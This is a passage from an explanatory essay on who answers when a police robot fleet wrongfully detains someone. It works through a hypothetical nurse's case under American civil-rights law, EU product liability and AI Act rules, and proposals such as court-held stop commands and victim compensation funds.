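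The Policing Project wants bodies outside the police, such as state attorneys general or inspectors general, to carry out routine audits. This would avoid the conflict of interest that the Post Office had over Horizon.

Independent review after the fact can draw on complaints, court rulings and evidence that didn't come from the robots. Such a review would have suited the English speed camera fault, since each camera record looked normal until somebody compared it with the sign. It is also the best design for questions of law, such as whether the rule base defines "disorderly" too broadly, because the reviewers can hear arguments from both sides. But it comes too late for someone a robot has injured, and it depends on people knowing that a robot has wronged them.

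Of these designs, only a stop command can restrain the people in charge of the fleet. The Policing Project proposes requiring manufacturers to be able to disable robots that a police force uses unlawfully. But a manufacturer may not want to switch off a paying customer's robots, and it could threaten to do so in a price dispute. It would be better to give control of the stop command to a court or an elected council.

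The command also has to work against police who don't want to obey it. If it travels through the police's own server, the police can block it. Instead, the robots could be designed to enter their safe state unless they receive a new permission code from the court every morning, so the court could stop them by withholding the code. But an attack on the court's computers could then disable the whole fleet, and a government planning a coup would try to seize the codes. The city should also practise using the command at least once a year, because otherwise it may discover during an emergency that some of the robots never received the software that makes them stop.

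## Who answers for a wrongful act

Stopping a faulty fleet does not help the people it has already wronged. Suppose a state law lets police detain anyone who breaks a court order to stay away from a certain place. A city programs its robots to detain someone only if face-recognition software matches them to such an order and their identity document shows the same name. On Tuesday evening, a coder adds a new kind of order to this rule and accidentally deletes the identity check.

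A robot outside the railway station matches Ana, a nurse on her way to work, to a woman banned from the station. It grips her wrist for 40 minutes while she holds out her driving licence. A remote supervisor watching 20 robots gets an alert but doesn't cancel the detention. Ana has a sprained wrist and loses a day's pay.

| Who | Part in the detention | Likely excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Allowed robots to detain people | It didn't write the code |
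| Rule coder | Deleted the identity check | Testers should have caught the slip |
| Manufacturer | Built a robot that could hold someone for 40 minutes | The robot followed the city's rule |
| Police chief | Put the robots on the street with one supervisor for every 20 | He couldn't have foreseen this error |
| Remote supervisor | Left the detention in place | He had seconds to decide and couldn't see the licence |

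Each excuse is partly true, and if a court accepted all of them, nobody would have to answer for what happened to Ana.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its owner could predict, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either.

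Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). It is unfair to blame the programmer if they warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, or to blame the commanding officer, who can't control which target it chooses. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death.

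Responsibility for the deleted identity check is fairly easy to assign, since the check was ordinary code and a record of the edit would show who made it and who approved it. The false match is harder to blame on anyone, because the recognition model learned from a vast number of photographs and no engineer decided that it should confuse these two women.

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the people who chose to deploy the machine are responsible for the risk they took. The police chief didn't know that Ana would be the victim, but he knew that face recognition sometimes picks the wrong person, and he let robots detain people anyway. Many legal systems treat owners of dangerous animals this way, and make them pay for an attack even if nobody could have predicted it.

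This reply works less well for punishment than for compensation, which doesn't require anyone to be wicked or even careless. If the robot had killed Ana, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that a particular person had been reckless or grossly negligent, and might find only a coder who made a slip and a chief who followed the supplier's advice.

### Blaming the nearest human

Green warned that human oversight can shift blame onto the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over a machine can absorb the blame and protect the company behind it.

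In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of long, dull monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

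The supervisor in Ana's case has a better defence than Vasquez, but he is easy to blame because his name is in the log beside the alert. *Policing Police Robots* warns that a human in the loop may mean little if that person can't tell how the robot reached its conclusion. The supervisor probably won't have to pay Ana, because American cities usually pay damages on behalf of their officers. He could still lose his job, but if the city changed nothing else, his replacement would be no better able to help the next person in Ana's position.

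### Suing people under American law

Ana's main way to get compensation in the United States would be to sue under Section 1983, a civil-rights law from 1871. The section, titled *Civil action for deprivation of rights* in the U.S. Code, makes "every person" who uses state authority to violate someone's constitutional rights liable to the victim.

A robot is almost certainly not a "person" who can be sued under Section 1983. The closest precedent is *Dye v. Wargo* (2001), which concerned a police dog that bit a man running from an officer. The Seventh Circuit held that nobody can sue a dog under Section 1983. The legal definition of a person includes companies, so Ana might be able to sue a contractor that ran the robots for the city.

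She would also have to show that the detention violated the Constitution, which detaining the wrong person doesn't always do. In *Hill v. California* (1971), police looking for a man named Hill found another man in his flat and arrested him, even though he showed them identification in his own name. The Supreme Court held that their mistake was reasonable, partly because suspects often carry false documents. Ana could reply that those officers at least considered the document, while the robot ignored hers.

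Even if she proved a violation, the supervisor and the police chief could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues explain that, in practice, victims need an earlier case with nearly identical facts. They cite a man who was sitting with his arms raised when police released a dog on him. An earlier court had ruled against releasing a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the judges decided the two cases were not similar enough. Every new sensor or update on a robot could give the police another reason to argue that the facts are new.

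The chief also isn't liable merely for being in charge. Ana would have to show that his own decisions violated her rights. The coder might have less protection if she worked for a contractor, because in 1997 the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison.

Responsibility for wrongful arrests based on face recognition is already spread across several people and agencies. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, names the investigating officer personally and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The Jacksonville sheriff's office had access to a face database maintained by a third agency, the Pinellas County sheriff's office.

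### Is a programmed rule a city policy?

Ana would probably prefer to sue the city, which can't claim qualified immunity. In *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city can't use its officers' good faith as a defence either. But under *Monell v. New York City Dept. of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employs the officer who did wrong. Schwartz (2025), in *Monell's Untapped Potential*, calls this requirement one of the most powerful barriers to compensation under Section 1983.

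When a human officer harms someone, the written policy is seldom the cause. The National Police Accountability Project gives the example of a department that tells its officers to use reasonable force. If an officer then uses too much, the policy didn't cause the harm. A robot, however, does exactly what its programmed rules specify. If those rules required every robot to detain people on a face match alone, Ana could argue that the city's rule directly caused her detention.

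The argument is strong if the police chief chose that rule. *The Role of Fault in § 1983 Municipal Liability* explains that a city can be liable for a general unconstitutional rule or even for a single unconstitutional decision by an official with the power to make policy. A chief who approved a low threshold for face matches, or removed the identity check to save time, could easily fit that description.

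The case against the city is much weaker if a junior coder deleted the identity check by mistake. The city would say that its official policy was to check identity documents, and that the coder had no authority to change it. The Supreme Court has described policy as a deliberate choice among alternatives, and nobody chose to delete the check. The city might add that it was only enforcing state law, which is generally not enough to make a city liable, according to Wiki Law School's *Section 1983 Litigation/Municipal Liability*. This defence would probably fail here, because state law didn't require the city to ignore Ana's licence.

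Ana could instead try to prove a custom. Courts require the practice to be persistent and widespread, a test suited to habits that spread through a police force over years. If 1,000 robots wrongly held 200 people in a single morning, the practice would be widespread but hardly persistent. Her case would be stronger if the city had received complaints on Wednesday and left the rule running until Friday. Schwartz suggests that plaintiffs use a department's disregard of earlier lawsuits in a similar way.

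With programmed rules, it is therefore easier to sue a city for its leaders' decisions than for its staff's mistakes. This could tempt a city to let coders publish rules without a senior official's approval, so that nobody with authority had adopted them. A legislature could prevent this by declaring that any rule running on a fleet counts as the operator's official policy.

Moving the rule base to the state government would create another obstacle. The Western District of Wisconsin (2007) refused to let a prisoner add a state prisons department to his lawsuit because states and their agencies are not "persons" under Section 1983 either. If the state wrote the faulty rule, Ana couldn't use that law to get damages from the state, and the city could say it had only followed instructions.

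### Suing in Europe

If Ana lived in the European Union, she could also consider a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly includes software and covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. She would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer had been careless. A robot sold before that date stays under the 1985 rules unless somebody later modifies it substantially.

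The directive has no exemption for products that police use, but it covers only some kinds of harm, including physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Ana could claim for her sprained wrist and any pay she lost because of it. She couldn't claim under the directive for the 40 minutes themselves, and if the robot had held her gently, she might have no claim under it.

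A manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates it controls, but here the city's own coder changed the rule. The manufacturer would say that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Ana might reply that the edit was a substantial modification, which can make the person responsible for it liable as a manufacturer. The directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so lawyers could argue about whether a file of legal rules is software or information.

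Other European laws would help her more with the detention. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained unlawfully an enforceable right to compensation. EU countries must also let people claim damages from police who unlawfully process their personal data, which includes face matches.

The AI Act regulates police systems but doesn't provide compensation. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, keeping logs and assessing risks, won't apply to the listed police uses until December 2027, or to AI in certain regulated products until 2 August 2028. The listed police uses include face recognition at a distance and software that evaluates evidence, but don't clearly include a robot that only detects cyclists running red lights. Each country can decide whether to fine its public authorities for breaking the Act.

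One part of the Act has applied since February 2025 and would cover Ana. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Even for those purposes, nobody may rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms a person's legal position. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so claims for carelessness still depend mostly on national law.

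### Getting hold of the proof

Wherever she sues, Ana would need evidence from the other side's computers, as the subpostmasters did. She would need the rule as it stood at 8:10 on Wednesday, and the previous version, to show that somebody deleted the identity check. The robot's video should show her holding out the licence. The server's log should show when the supervisor got the alert, what was on his screen and how many other alerts he had. Complaints from other people would help her show that the city already knew.

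Ana would have to act quickly. In March 2026, Washington state passed a law on number-plate readers that requires police to delete the data after 21 days unless they need it as evidence, according to HeraldNet's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). The law also exempts the data from public disclosure except for research. Both rules protect drivers' privacy, but if a city applied them to its robots, Ana would have three weeks to find a lawyer who could demand that the city keep the video. The EU's AI Act will require police to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months.

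American courts can order a city to hand over documents, but usually only after a judge has decided that the lawsuit is plausible. To sue the city, Ana must describe a policy or custom that caused her detention, and the best evidence of it may be in a rule base she has never seen. Minnesota Lawyer (2023) reports on a Minnesota lawsuit over a face-recognition arrest, in which Kylese Perryman argued that the local authorities were liable through policy, custom and poor training. A judge rejected Perryman's claims for false arrest and failure to train officers.

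A claim that gets further can need a lot of evidence. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* lists the records from the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face recognition match. His side used three expert reports, on face recognition, eyewitnesses and police practices. The records the police produced included the report on the match, their policy presentation and documents about buying the software. Few people could pay for such a case over a sprained wrist and 40 lost minutes.

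The manufacturer may also say that its software is a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, although the company that produced the score would not reveal how it weighed the factors. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court instead ordered that a defendant's expert be given confidential access to a DNA program's source code. That order protects the company from competitors while letting the defendant's expert check the program. In Ana's case, the city should have an even weaker claim to keep the rule base secret, because the rule base contains the law.

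The Product Liability Directive helps victims more on this point. Once Ana had made a plausible case, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

Even if Ana gets the evidence, the judge might trust the machine too much. In *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Sinha examined many American court opinions and found that judges do not insist on testing the reliability of technology that police use to justify stops and searches. She argues that judges should consider reliability when deciding whether a stop was reasonable. Judges often defer to officers because of their training and experience, but *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* argues that automation undermines this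 reason for deference, since an officer who relies on a machine is not using a special skill.

A quick human check doesn't solve the problem. In April, the ACLU (2026) wrote to police in Montgomery County, Maryland, about Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent months in jail after a false facial recognition match. She had never been to Maryland before her arrest. The ACLU argues that a match can't justify an arrest if the only further check is someone comparing the two faces by eye.

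### Proposals for police robots

Isaacs and colleagues divide the harm that police robots cause into three types. If police give a robot a harmful order and it obeys, the police should usually pay. If a robot malfunctions during a proper task, such as by hitting a bystander while it patrols, the manufacturer should usually pay. If the robot completes a proper task in an unexpectedly dangerous way, such as by catching a robber but injuring people nearby, perhaps both the police and the manufacturer should pay.

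Ana's case doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. Nobody ordered the robot to detain an innocent nurse, the hardware worked, and the robot followed its rule. For a fleet, the list needs a fourth type, harm from a faulty rule, and whoever controls the rule base should pay for that harm.

Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police should perhaps bear more liability when they automate more, the reverse of the usual approach to self-driving cars. An expert interviewed by A&E reasoned that the operator is clearly to blame for a wrongful act by a remote-controlled robot, whereas a robot without an operator would probably lead to a product liability claim. A police force could then reduce its liability by removing the operator. The change Isaacs and colleagues suggest would remove that incentive.

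They also suggest that if a robot harmed someone who had done nothing careless, a court could presume that the manufacturer was at fault and let it use the robot's data to show otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on whoever has the logs. Courts sometimes make a similar inference of carelessness from the nature of an accident, for example when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. For a fleet, the presumption should also apply to the operator of the rule base.

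Because immunity would still block many claims, Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund modelled on the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Manufacturers and police forces would pay into it, and victims could claim for injuries and violations of their rights without proving fault. Regulators would charge more for robots with weak safety features or a history of claims.

The fund would suit Ana well, but a fleet is riskier to insure than a vaccine because one fault can harm thousands of people in a day. Suppose a city contributes $2,000 a year for each of its 1,000 robots, and the fund pays $5,000 for each wrongful detention. The city's $2 million would cover 400 detentions a year. A fault that led to 3,000 wrongful detentions would cost $15 million, or seven and a half years of the city's contributions. The fund would need a large reserve and contributions from many cities, preferably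 using different software.

Isaacs is also a director at the Policing Project, whose framework would prevent Ana's case instead of just compensating her. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that the framework would bar robots from using force and allow them to touch people only in limited circumstances, such as a rescue. A similar proposal from the ACLU of Florida rules out even pushing or nudging someone. If a city broke the rules, the Policing Project would let victims sue or give an independent body the power to compensate them. The right to sue would be worth little if officials could still claim qualified immunity, so a law based on the framework should deny them that defense.

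Isaacs and colleagues want legislatures to authorise only narrowly defined robots, so that police would need new permission for each new capability. A software update can add a capability to a fleet overnight, so the permission should cover what the robots may do as well as which model the city may buy. A robot approved to give warnings should need another vote before it could detain anyone.

American states have adopted little of this. Ohio passed a law on police drones in 2026 that requires warrants for some searches and bans lethal weapons on the drones. McGowan reports in *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* that the law also makes flight data public unless an exemption applies, which could help someone in Ana's position. But it doesn't cover robots on the ground. No state appears to have passed a law in 2025 or 2026 that settles who pays when a police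 robot detains the wrong person.

A Massachusetts bill came closer. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes the version before legislators in July 2026, which would ban using robots to restrain people and let victims sue for damages. But the bill makes exceptions for police, including in emergencies that involve an imminent threat. It would be hard to describe a nurse standing outside a station with her licence in her hand as an imminent threat.
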